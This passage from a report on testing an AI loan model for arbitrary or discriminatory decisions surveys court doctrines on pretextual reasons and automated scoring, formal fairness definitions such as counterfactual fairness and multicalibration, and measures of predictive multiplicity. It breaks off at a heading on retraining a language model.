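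The Supreme Court of India applied the idea to legislation in *Shayara Bano v Union of India* (2017). The judges voted three to two to set aside instant triple talaq, which let a Muslim husband end his marriage at once by saying a word of divorce three times. Two of the three judges in the majority relied on *manifest arbitrariness*. Justice Nariman defined it as acting capriciously, irrationally or without an adequate determining principle, and said it also covers excessive and disproportionate laws. He objected that a husband could break the marriage on a whim, without any attempt at reconciliation. The third judge, Justice Joseph, relied mainly on the practice being contrary to Islamic law.

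Critics find the doctrine indeterminate. The constitutional lawyer H. M. Seervai objected to the earlier rulings because they separated equality from any comparison between people. The court had said in a 1996 case, *State of Andhra Pradesh v McDowell*, that judges could not strike down a statute merely by calling it arbitrary, and Justice Nariman had to reject that view. His definition doesn't specify how adequate a determining principle must be, and "excessive" needs a further standard for what would be enough. The doctrine does describe the bank's inconsistent model better than the American doctrine does, since a decision that changes from run to run has no adequate determining principle. But it doesn't include a pass mark for consistency that a tester could use.

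### The real reason for rejecting a juror

To apply any of these tests, a judge has to know what the reason was. Someone who decides for a forbidden reason will usually give a different one, and American courts have dealt with this most often in jury selection. Lawyers may use a limited number of *peremptory strikes* to reject potential jurors without giving a reason. At James Batson's trial in Kentucky, the prosecutor used these strikes to remove all four Black people from the jury pool, and an all-white jury convicted Batson.

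In *Batson v Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court banned prosecutors from striking jurors because of their race and set out a three-step procedure. The defendant first points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of strikes. The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral reason. Finally, the judge decides whether the strike was discriminatory. The second step is easy to pass. In *Purkett v Elem* (1995), the court accepted a juror's long hair and beard as a race-neutral reason, and held that the reason need not even be plausible at that stage. The outcome therefore usually depends on the judge's decision in the third step.

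Judges at the third step consider the reason the prosecutor actually gave. Curtis Flowers's *Reply Brief* (2019) quotes an earlier ruling that a prosecutor must "stand or fall on the plausibility of the reasons he gives". The same prosecutor tried Flowers, a Black man, six times for four murders at a furniture store in Mississippi. Over the six trials, the state struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors it could have struck, publicdefenders.us reports. At the sixth trial it struck five of six, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court holds racial bias in jury selection unconstitutional* (2019).

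The prosecution also asked Black prospective jurors far more questions than white ones. Justia's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) counts 145 questions to the five Black people the prosecution struck and 12 to the 11 white people who joined the jury, or 29 per person against about one. Unequal questioning is evidence of a motive, and it also distorts the later evidence, because someone who asks one group far more questions will find more reasons to reject its members.

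In *Flowers v. Mississippi*, the US Supreme Court then compared individual jurors. The prosecution said it had struck Carolyn Wright, who was Black, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Walmart as Flowers's father. Several white jurors also knew people in the case or had ties to Flowers's family, but the prosecution did not explore those ties, as it should have if this was its real reason for striking Wright. The court held, by seven votes to two, that discrimination had substantially motivated the strike. It relied on all the facts together and did not decide whether any one would have been enough.

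The weak point of such comparisons is deciding how alike two jurors must be. A prosecutor can nearly always find some combination of facts that applies to only one person, so comparisons would almost never succeed if courts required an exact match. With a looser match, a real difference between the jurors may explain the strike. Justice Thomas, dissenting in the US Supreme Court, complained that the majority had almost entirely ignored the state's other reasons. For example, the furniture store had sued two of the five jurors, who also knew Flowers's family. Few defendants can show a judge strikes from six trials, as Flowers could. Justice Alito, who voted with the majority, called the case "likely one of a kind", according to SCOTUSblog.

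### A contrived reason for a census question

In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected a stated reason without determining the real one. The commerce secretary wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that he had begun exploring the question soon after taking office, with no sign of interest in voting rights, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it.

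Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the secretary, on the evidence before him, could reasonably have chosen to ask the question. He still sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived". It did not match the history of the decision, so a court could not use it to review that decision. He also accepted that a decision can be valid even if officials have further, unstated motives. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the court had never before set aside an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

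A tester could likewise show that a model's stated reason is unreliable without knowing which unstated factor produced the decision. But the justices had emails and drafts that predated the decision they were reviewing. For a language model, the only comparable record may be the stated reasoning that the tester is trying to check.

### California's list of suspect reasons

California's legislature responded to weaknesses in the *Batson* procedure by listing excuses that lawyers give for striking jurors. The list is in Section 231.7 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, which has applied to criminal trials since 2022 and to civil trials since 2026. A party who objects to a strike no longer has to prove intentional discrimination. The judge instead asks whether there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would see race, sex, religion or another protected characteristic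 as a factor in the strike.

The section also lists reasons that a judge must presume invalid. They include:

- distrusting the police, or having had a bad experience with them
- having a close relationship with someone whom the police have arrested
- living in a particular neighbourhood
- receiving state benefits
- not being a native English speaker
- dress or personal appearance.

Each of these reasons may correlate with race, so the list is in effect a list of proxies for race. Another entry covers any reason that applies equally to a juror from another group whom the lawyer did not strike. The statute thus includes the comparison made in Flowers's case.

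A lawyer can overcome the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person would see the reason as unrelated to the juror's group, and that the reason bears on the juror's ability to be fair. For some entries, the lawyer can make a serious argument on the second point. Someone who deeply distrusts the police, for example, may find it hard to weigh an officer's evidence impartially. The legislature decided that lawyers had used such reasons as pretexts for discrimination often enough to justify making them harder to use.

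The bank could adopt a similar rule, under which postcode and non-native English are presumed to be bad reasons unless the lender shows that they bear on repayment and do not stand in for religion or national origin. This would address proxies directly, which OpenAI's fairness rule does not. But someone must identify the proxies in advance. California's drafters could learn from decades of jury strikes, while a new model may rely on a combination of inputs that no lawyer has ever offered as an excuse. For those cases the statute uses a reasonable-person standard, which is no more predictable than the other standards that judges use.

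### Two automated scores in court

American judges have also reviewed automated decisions. In *K.W. v Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The formula turned an assessor's record of each person's needs into a yearly budget. Many budgets fell sharply, and the state did not properly explain why in its notices.

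In 2016 a federal judge held that Idaho's budget formula arbitrarily deprived people of benefits and violated their right to due process, meaning fair procedures before the state takes something away. Idaho had built the formula from old spending records after discarding a large share of them as incomplete or implausible. It had not regularly tested whether the budgets met people's needs. People who wanted to appeal also lacked the information and clear standards they needed to show that a budget was wrong.

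*Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned scores that a private company calculated for teachers. Each score estimated how much a teacher had improved pupils' test results compared with a statistical expectation, and the district could use a low score as a reason for dismissal. The company kept its method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores or find errors. The judge ruled that their due process claim could go to trial, but the district later settled, so no court made a final ruling on the system.

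The same judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools and the scores had some connection with the aim of better teaching. A score can therefore misjudge many people and still pass rationality review. In both cases, people could not check or contest the result, and Idaho had also relied on a poorly supported formula. Neither ruling depended on a forbidden ground or a hidden motive. Private companies do not owe anyone constitutional due process, so the pending suits over hiring software rely on statutes.

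### Tests for a loan model

Each doctrine suggests something that a tester could do with the bank's model.

| Doctrine | Test | Result that counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Wednesbury*, *Padfield*, *State Farm* | Change a detail, then check whether it bears on repayment | The detail changes decisions but has no bearing on repayment |
| *Olech* | Resubmit a file and compare it with nearly identical ones | Decisions differ although a clear standard applies |
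| Manifest arbitrariness | Look for a principle that fits the decisions | Nobody can find one |
| *Flowers* | Find approved files to which the cited reason applies equally | The reason counts against one group and not another |
| *Department of Commerce* | Remove the cited problem and run the file again | The model still refuses, with the same probability |
| Section 231.7 | Compare the criteria in use with a list of known proxies | The model uses one, and the lender cannot justify it |
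| Idaho and Houston | Ask an outsider to reproduce and contest a decision | The outsider cannot |

To test *relevance to purpose*, the bank must first write the purpose down. Suppose formal writing raises approvals by eight percentage points. The bank can check its past loans to see whether formal writers repaid more often than informal writers with the same income, debts and repayment history. If they did not, the criterion fails; otherwise it passes this test but may still fail the others. Past loans are an imperfect guide because they include no repayment records for applicants the bank refused.

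A *comparison of like cases* can start from the reasons the model gives. Suppose the model refuses 200 applicants, citing less than two years in their current job, but the tester finds 300 approved applicants who had been in their jobs for just as short a time. Job history alone cannot explain the refusals. If most of the 200 wrote informally and most of the 300 wrote formally, writing style may be the real criterion. The two groups may still differ in income or debts, which is the kind of objection Justice Thomas raised. The tester can settle this with a paired test, which cannot be run on a prosecutor.

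*Consistency of explanation* is easier to check. The tester runs a refused loan application through the model ten times and records the reason given each time. If the reason is debts in five runs and job history in the other five, the bank cannot truthfully tell the applicant why it refused the loan. Consistent reasons are weaker evidence for the model than inconsistent ones are against it, because an unstated factor may still be deciding every run.

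### Deference, missing records and single cases

Judges often defer to the body that made the decision. Lord Greene would not replace the council's view of children's welfare with his own, because Parliament had given that choice to the council. The Supreme Court likewise left the safety agency to judge how far its field studies of seatbelts applied to other drivers. A developer has no such reason to defer to its own model and can set a much stricter standard than "no reasonable authority could have decided this". A regulator reviewing the bank's choice of criteria is in a position closer to the judge's, since lenders are entitled to some freedom in how they assess risk.

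Review also depends on a record of reasons, but the rules about missing reasons differ. The safety agency lost because it had not discussed airbags, while Oregon gave no reason for dismissing Engquist and won. A bank that followed Oregon's example would have its model return only "approve" or "refuse". Nobody could then compare a stated reason with the decision, although a tester could still change the inputs and see whether the decision changed.

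Courts also see only the cases that somebody brings, usually one at a time and after the harm is done. Flowers's lawyers could show a pattern because one prosecutor had tried him six times. An applicant with a single refusal has nothing to compare it with and may not suspect that prose style played a part. A developer can test the model on thousands of files before it makes any real decisions. But averages over those files can hide a case like Olech's, in which the model treats one applicant much worse than everyone else, so a tester also needs to look at the individual files with the largest unexplained differences.

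## Formal definitions of a permissible decision

Judges can decide case by case what "other status" covers, but a developer who wants to test a model on thousands of files needs a condition that a computer can check. Computer scientists have proposed several such conditions, and each could replace the bank's phrase "any other irrelevant ground". They differ in what the developer has to supply and in whether they cover a criterion that nobody listed.

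### Four applicants

Suppose four people apply to the bank with identical incomes, debts and repayment histories. In their city, Protestants live in the north and Catholics in the south. The model receives each applicant's postcode and paragraph of prose but not their religion. Each applicant stands for a quarter of the bank's customers, and the last column gives the share of people like them who repay.

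| Applicant | Religion | District | Writing | Probability of approval | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Protestant | North | Formal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ben | Protestant | North | Informal | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Clara | Catholic | South | Formal | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| David | Catholic | South | Informal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model adds 0.2 for a northern address and 0.2 for formal writing. Both predict repayment, but the real differences are 0.1 for the address and 0.3 for the writing, so the model gives the address too much weight and the writing too little.

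### Removing the listed attributes

The simplest definition is *fairness through unawareness*. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, state it as a ban on explicitly using protected attributes. If *A* stands for the listed attributes and *X* for everything else in the file, the decision must be a function of *X* alone:

decision = *f*(*X*)

The developer supplies only the list. The bank's model passes because it does not take religion as an input, and it would pass however it used postcodes and prose.

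Removing an attribute from the inputs to a decision can introduce unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple version, a person's liking for red cars is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is the part due to race and *U* is aggressiveness. An insurer that knows both *X* and *A* can subtract *A* from *X* and charge for aggressiveness alone, but one that knows only *X* will charge members of that race more because they like red cars.

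### A distance between people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Their definition, *individual fairness*, limits how differently a system may treat any two people *x* and *y*:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities the system gives to each possible outcome for *x*, and *D* measures how far two such sets differ. The developer supplies *d*, a distance measuring how different the two people are for the task. For a yes-or-no loan decision, one standard choice of *D* is the gap between the two approval probabilities, so the condition becomes |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

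Suppose the bank bases its distance on income, debts and repayment history. The four applicants are then at distance 0 from each other and must all have the same chance of approval. The model breaks this condition for every pair except Ben and Clara. The condition excludes postcode and writing style without listing them, because any detail that adds nothing to the distance may not affect the decision. If the bank persuades a regulator that writing style is relevant to repayment, and the distance allows 0.2 for it, the gap between Anna and Ben becomes acceptable, but the gap between Anna and Clara is still too large.

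The choice of *d* therefore determines which details count as irrelevant. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They also point out that lenders already use credit scores as a kind of distance. Using credit scores would hardly solve the bank's problem, since they may include the criteria in dispute.

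People also cannot rate every pair of files, because a bank with 2,000 files has nearly two million pairs. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to use a human arbiter, but an arbiter could judge only a sample. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) explains that no method can guarantee the condition for all pairs from sampled distances.

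Individual fairness also allows inconsistent decisions. If the model approved each of the four applicants with probability 0.6, every gap would be 0, so the condition would hold, but chance would still decide who got a loan.

### A causal graph

Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness*, under which a person should get the same decision in the actual world and in a world where they belonged to a different group. The developer draws a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and writes an equation for each effect. The condition is:

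*P*(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a′*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

*Ŷ* is the decision, and *U* is the set of background facts about the person that nothing in the graph causes. The subscript *A*←*a′* means setting the listed attribute to another value, *a′*, and letting its effects follow. The equation must hold for every outcome *y* and every possible value *a′*.

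For Clara, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer her background facts from her file, for example that she writes carefully.
2. Set her religion to Protestant.
3. Recalculate everything that religion affects, and then the decision.

The bank's graph has an arrow from religion to district. If Clara were Protestant, she would therefore live in the north, and her chance of approval would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, so the model fails.

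This definition changes Clara's religion and whatever depends on it, including where she lives. It is easily misread as holding everything else fixed, as in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), where a loan applicant's race or gender changes "provided all other attributes remain constant". On that reading, Clara stays in the south, her chance stays at 0.7 and the model passes, so the test misses the effect of the postcode.

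The definition covers an unlisted criterion only if it is an effect of a listed one. Neither version of the definition covers formal writing, because the bank's graph has no arrow from religion to writing. If Catholic schools in the city taught in another language, the developer would add that arrow, and the definition would then cover prose style.

The definition can also exclude reasons that most people would permit. If local employers discriminate against Catholics, religion affects income, so the bank may no longer use income directly. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when they predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex influenced both entrance scores and earlier grades, so they used neither directly. One of their models estimated a hidden trait, "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. Another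 used only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. These models' typical errors were about 5% to 6% larger than those of a model that used all the data, including race and sex.

Developers now make the open-ended judgement when they choose the arrows and equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are generally "unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Two careful developers could draw different graphs for the same city and might never be able to tell from the bank's records which was right.

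Researchers also disagree about whether the graph is worth the effort. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the definition amounts to equal approval rates across groups. On several datasets, two simple benchmarks based on that idea were fairer, more accurate and more efficient than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. If they are right, the bank need only compare its approval rates, which are 0.8 for Protestants and 0.6 for Catholics. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

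### A list of permitted reasons

A developer who wants to keep income as a reason can declare it acceptable even though religion influences it. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls such a feature a *resolving variable*. Its standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. According to *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020), the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Anyone who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable will conclude that this route from sex to admission was not discriminatory.

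Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes that a developer can take. A "skeptic" treats every causal path from the listed attribute to the decision as discriminatory unless a resolving variable lies on it. Someone with the "benevolent" view allows every path except those through features that the developer has named as proxies. Their condition for a named proxy *P* is that setting it to different values makes no difference overall:

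*P*(*Ŷ* | do(*P* = *p*)) = *P*(*Ŷ* | do(*P* = *p′*))

"Do" means setting a value rather than observing it. If the bank set all four postcodes to the north, the average chance of approval would be 0.8, and if it set them to the south, 0.6. The model therefore fails if the bank has named postcode as a proxy. It also fails if a skeptical bank's resolving variables are income, debts and repayment history, but it passes if the bank accepts postcode as a resolving variable.

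Deleting the proxy may not remove its effect. Suppose living in the north raises an applicant's income score by 2 points, and the model adds 0.05 to the chance of approval for each point. Without the postcode as an input, the model still adds 0.10 to northerners' chance of approval through their income scores. To cancel this, it needs the postcode so that it can subtract 0.10 for a northern address. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear example, the proxy's direct weight and its indirect effect must sum to zero.

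The paper also proves that no statistic computed from observed data can settle in general whether a forbidden path exists. The bank is better placed than an outside statistician to test how postcodes affect its decisions, since it can change the postcodes in its files and rerun the model. But it can't test how religion affects postcodes in the same way, because it can't change people's religion to see where they would move.

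The skeptic's rule is narrower than the permitted-reasons rule from the start of this report, because it covers only paths that begin at a listed attribute. Nothing in the bank's graph leads from religion to writing, so the preference for formal prose passes. A full permitted-reasons rule would require that, for applicants with the same permitted features *r*, no other detail *z* makes any difference:

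*P*(approve | *r*, *z*) = *P*(approve | *r*, *z′*)

The model breaks this rule through both postcode and writing. The rule needs no causal graph, but it still has the familiar problems with incomplete lists and proxies.

### Very large classes of groups

A developer can also leave reasons aside and check how the model treats many groups, since checking only a few can miss unfair treatment of others. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a system that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making models fair often satisfy the test for each attribute alone but substantially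 fail it for combined groups.

Under *subgroup fairness*, the developer chooses a class of groups *G*, and every group *g* in it must satisfy:

*α*(*g*) × *β*(*g*) ≤ *γ*

Here *α* is the group's share of the population, *β* is the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, and *γ* is the tolerance. Catholics make up half of the bank's applicants, and their approval rate is 0.6 against 0.7 overall, so *αβ* is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The model fails if the tolerance is 0.04. Applicants who write informally have the same figures, but Kearns and colleagues build groups only from protected attributes, so the test does not cover them. It can also miss small groups. If the model refused everyone in a group that made up 1% of applicants, *αβ* would be only 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007.

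Kearns and colleagues point out that the class cannot include every possible group, because one could then accuse any imperfect system of unfairness to the people it got wrong. They limit the class to groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum of them. Even so, they prove that, under standard assumptions about what computers can do, no efficient method is guaranteed to find an unfair group in every case. But finding such a group is equivalent to predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes, and ordinary learning methods often do that well in practice.

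Their own method uses two competing programs. One searches for the group treated worst, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that unfairness while keeping errors low. They tested it on data about 1,994 American communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime and treating 18 race-related attributes as protected. Predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong about 30% of the time. Their model was wrong about 12% of the time with an unfairness of 0.025, and about 21% of the time with none. Making it fair to all these groups therefore lost about half of its improvement over predicting low crime everywhere.

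Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, instead require accurate predictions for every group in a class. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the people to whom it gives a 0.7 chance of repaying do repay. *Multicalibration* extends this to every group *S* in a class *C* and every score *v*:

|*v* − average true probability among members of *S* with score *v*| ≤ *α*

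In this formula, *α* is the permitted error. The class contains groups that exceed a minimum size and that a limited computation can identify from the data, such as those defined by four attributes or by a small decision tree. The groups need not involve a protected attribute. For example, "informal writers who have recently moved house" would qualify if the data included both facts.

The bank can therefore cover many groups without naming each one. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are nearly 63 million groups defined by the values of four features. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, but the data needed grows only with its logarithm. Greater precision, however, requires much more data. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, which they go on to improve, halving the permitted error multiplies the data needed by 64. Their method can correct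 an existing model without increasing its overall error.

The bank's approval probabilities can also be treated as predictions of repayment. The model is perfectly calibrated over all customers, since Ben and Clara both score 0.7 and on average 70% of people like them repay. It is not calibrated among Catholics, because people like Clara repay 80% of the time. Multicalibration corrects the scores for each religion, giving Anna 0.9, Ben 0.6, Clara 0.8 and David 0.5. The effect of a northern address falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the effect of formal writing rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If formal writing was an impermissible reason, the correction has made the model worse.

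Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim to prevent unfairness that a system adds when it learns from data, and they leave aside unfairness already in the data. Their definition therefore permits the use of any criterion that predicts loan repayment accurately, even religion.

### Where the judgement goes

| Definition, as the bank applied it | Postcode | Formal writing | What someone still has to judge |
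|---|---|---|---|
| Religion removed from the input | Passes | Passes | Which attributes to list |
| Individual fairness, distance based on finances | Fails | Fails | How different any two people are |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Passes | What religion causes |
| Skeptic's rule, finances as resolving variables | Fails | Passes | Which effects of religion are acceptable |
| Full permitted-reasons rule | Fails | Fails | Every reason that may count |
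| Subgroup fairness, groups by religion | Fails | Passes | Which groups to compare |
| Multicalibration, groups by religion | Too much weight | Too little weight | Which groups to compare, and whether to trust the data |

Individual fairness and the full permitted-reasons rule come closest to handling an open-ended list of impermissible reasons, because they forbid using any detail that nobody has justified. The other definitions allow a detail unless it is connected in some way to a listed attribute or a chosen group. A bank worried about criteria it has not thought of should prefer the stricter default, although it will then have to justify many harmless distinctions.

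All of these definitions still require judgement. The legal scholar Peter Westen made a similar point about equality in 1982, arguing that "treat like cases alike" has no content until someone specifies what makes cases alike (recounted in Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*). Formal definitions make that choice visible, so a regulator can object to a published distance measure or to a particular entry in a list of permitted reasons. This is harder to do with the phrase "any other irrelevant ground".

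### Can anyone switch a religion?

Counterfactual fairness and the skeptic's rule both treat religion as a single variable in a graph that a developer can set to another value. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects this model of discrimination, in which researchers look for a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to illustrate the objection. Sunday Mass and the authority of the pope are part of what being Catholic is, not separate effects of it in the way that a broken window is a separate effect of a thrown stone. But a causal graph of this kind needs each arrow to stand for a distinct mechanism that someone could alter without changing the others. If every Catholic replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, the graph would imply that "Catholic" still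 meant the same thing and had the same other effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. To isolate the "direct effect" of sex on admission at Berkeley, a researcher holds the choice of department fixed. This assumes that being a woman would mean the same in a world where women and men applied to mathematics equally often. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, and that such meanings make sex discrimination a special kind of wrong.

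The bank would face this problem with Clara's file. Suppose her bank statements show monthly gifts to a parish and fees to a Catholic school. If a tester changes only her stated religion to Protestant, the file describes an unlikely applicant. If the tester also changes the gifts and fees, they have to decide which other details, such as her address, count as part of her Catholicism.

Kusner and colleagues seem to offer the best reply. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers already randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. There is likewise a definite answer to how the model responds when someone changes "Catholic" to "Protestant" on one form, even if a religion cannot be altered line by line as a file can.

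This reply successfully defends the experiment, but it does not show that the result measures religious discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination, and that such studies could establish or discredit claims in court. A tester can avoid overclaiming by reporting exactly which lines changed. Readers would then not mistake a finding of no effect from one altered word for proof that the model ignores religion.

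The objection matters less for individual fairness and the full permitted-reasons rule, because neither requires anyone to imagine Clara as a Protestant. It still applies to some extent, because whoever sets the distance between Clara and Anna has to decide what their different circumstances mean, and Dwork and colleagues accept that comparing people from different groups may take human insight.

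### Is irrelevance what makes a reason wrong?

The bank's catch-all is based on the assumption that a bad reason is an irrelevant one. This view is well established in work on equality of opportunity. Dwork and colleagues quote Calsamiglia, who writes that philosophers define such equality as making people's well-being independent of their "irrelevant characteristics" and disagree mainly about which characteristics those are. On this view, if neither postcode nor playing chess has anything to do with repayment, favouring applicants from northern postcodes is wrong for the same reason as favouring applicants who play chess.

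Other philosophers think that discrimination is a different wrong. Deborah Hellman argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans them, which resembles the dignity test in South African law. On Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account, as Weerts and colleagues summarise it, discrimination means treating someone worse, for no good reason, than people in a similar situation who belong to a different *socially salient* group. A group is socially salient if perceived membership of it affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life. In the bank's city, Catholics are such a group but chess players are not.

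Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test the difference with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. They accept that this may be wrong, perhaps because the officer has a duty to judge applicants on academic criteria. But they do not think it is the same wrong as rejecting women, because earlobes have no social meaning.

The relevance view has trouble when a listed ground, such as religion, predicts repayment. A defender can answer that a reason must be relevant to a legitimate purpose, and that lending by religion is not one. That answer may be right, but the view then depends mostly on what "legitimate" means, and explaining that is likely to involve history, stigma or dignity.

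The relevance view looks stronger when one system makes a great many decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that earlobes would become a proper subject for discrimination rules if society began to treat people differently because of them. One officer's grudge does not change how society treats people. But if most of a country's lenders used a model that penalised informal prose, it could shut the same people out of credit everywhere, and their way of writing might acquire a social meaning it did not have before.

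OpenAI's fairness rule covers both kinds of wrong, since it tells the model to ignore "irrelevant details" and not to discriminate by protected traits. To test for discrimination, a tester can start with groups that already matter in society and look for their proxies. A preference for chess players would also breach the instruction to ignore irrelevant details, and a tester looking for breaches of that kind has no such list to start from.

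## Measurements of inconsistent decisions

Even if a tester establishes that the bank's model ignores chess, writing style and postcodes, an applicant's result may still depend on luck. Luck is in one way easier to measure than bad reasons, because nobody has to judge which criteria are permissible. The tester repeats a decision while changing something that plainly should not matter, such as the random numbers used in training or the time of the request, and counts how often the outcome changes.

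### Equally accurate models that disagree

Research on this problem began with models that always give the same answer to the same file. When a developer trains such a model on past loans, many other models could fit the records about as well, and some of them would give the same person a different decision. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this *predictive multiplicity*.

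The smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25, and four simple scoring rules. Each rule is wrong about a different group and right about the other three, so all four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people. The developer can't use accuracy to choose between the rules, yet the choice determines which group gets the wrong decisions.

To measure the problem, Marx and colleagues take the most accurate model, *h*₀, and consider every model *h* whose error rate is at most a small amount higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whom at least one of these models would treat differently from *h*₀. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer replaced *h*₀ with a single competitor:

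ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*h*</sub> 1[*h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ≠ *h*₀(*x<sub>i</sub>*)]

discrepancy = max<sub>*h*</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1[*h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ≠ *h*₀(*x<sub>i</sub>*)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two models disagree about person *i* and 0 if they agree. In the small example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

Marx and colleagues then used COMPAS, a much-studied set of records on American defendants, to predict who would be rearrested. Among models at most one percentage point less accurate than the best, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The choice of model can also affect some groups more than others. In one dataset on violent crime, it affected 72.9% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white ones.

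These models were wrong about a third of the time, which leaves them much room to disagree. Discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance, so a lender whose best model errs on 5% of files would face a discrepancy of at most 11% at the same one-point tolerance. Marx and colleagues also ran a more ordinary search, fitting 1,100 models with one standard technique, and found an ambiguity of only 10%, compared with 44% using their exact method. A developer who retrains a model a few times can therefore detect this kind of inconsistency but can't rule it out.

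### Self-consistency, voting and abstaining

Ambiguity treats a person whom one model in a hundred would refuse the same as a person over whom the models split evenly. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead measure *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person. They train *B* models on random resamples of the data. If *B*₁ of them approve the person and *B*₀ refuse, then:

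self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Suppose the bank retrains its model 100 times, and 70 versions approve an applicant while 30 refuse. Self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 70 × 30)/(100 × 99), or about 0.58. An even split gives about 0.5 and unanimity gives 1, so a 70% majority scores much closer to an even split than to unanimity.

On COMPAS, about half of the people scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5. Decisions were more consistent on Old Adult, a set of US census records for predicting who has a high income. Most people there scored above 0.9, though decisions were less consistent for men than for women.

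Letting many models vote makes most decisions more stable, but it does little for someone over whom the models split evenly, since a new batch of models might produce the opposite majority. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when self-consistency falls below 0.75, which means that at least 86 of 100 models have to agree. At this threshold, almost half of the people in COMPAS would get no decision. On Old Adult, the error rate fell from 17% to 8% among the people the system still decided about, and it would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the rest. A variant that voted before checking for agreement abstained less often but had an error rate of 14%.

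Cooper and colleagues also found, without having set out to look for it, that averaging over many models nearly eliminated the differences in error rates between groups on almost every dataset, even without any technique designed to make the models fair. They concluded that earlier researchers, who usually compared a handful of models, had often mistaken chance differences for bias. A tester who finds a gap between Catholics and Protestants in one version of the bank's model should therefore check whether it persists when the model is retrained. But even a gap that arose by chance means fewer loans for one group, because applicants face only the version that the bank uses.

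### Retraining a language model

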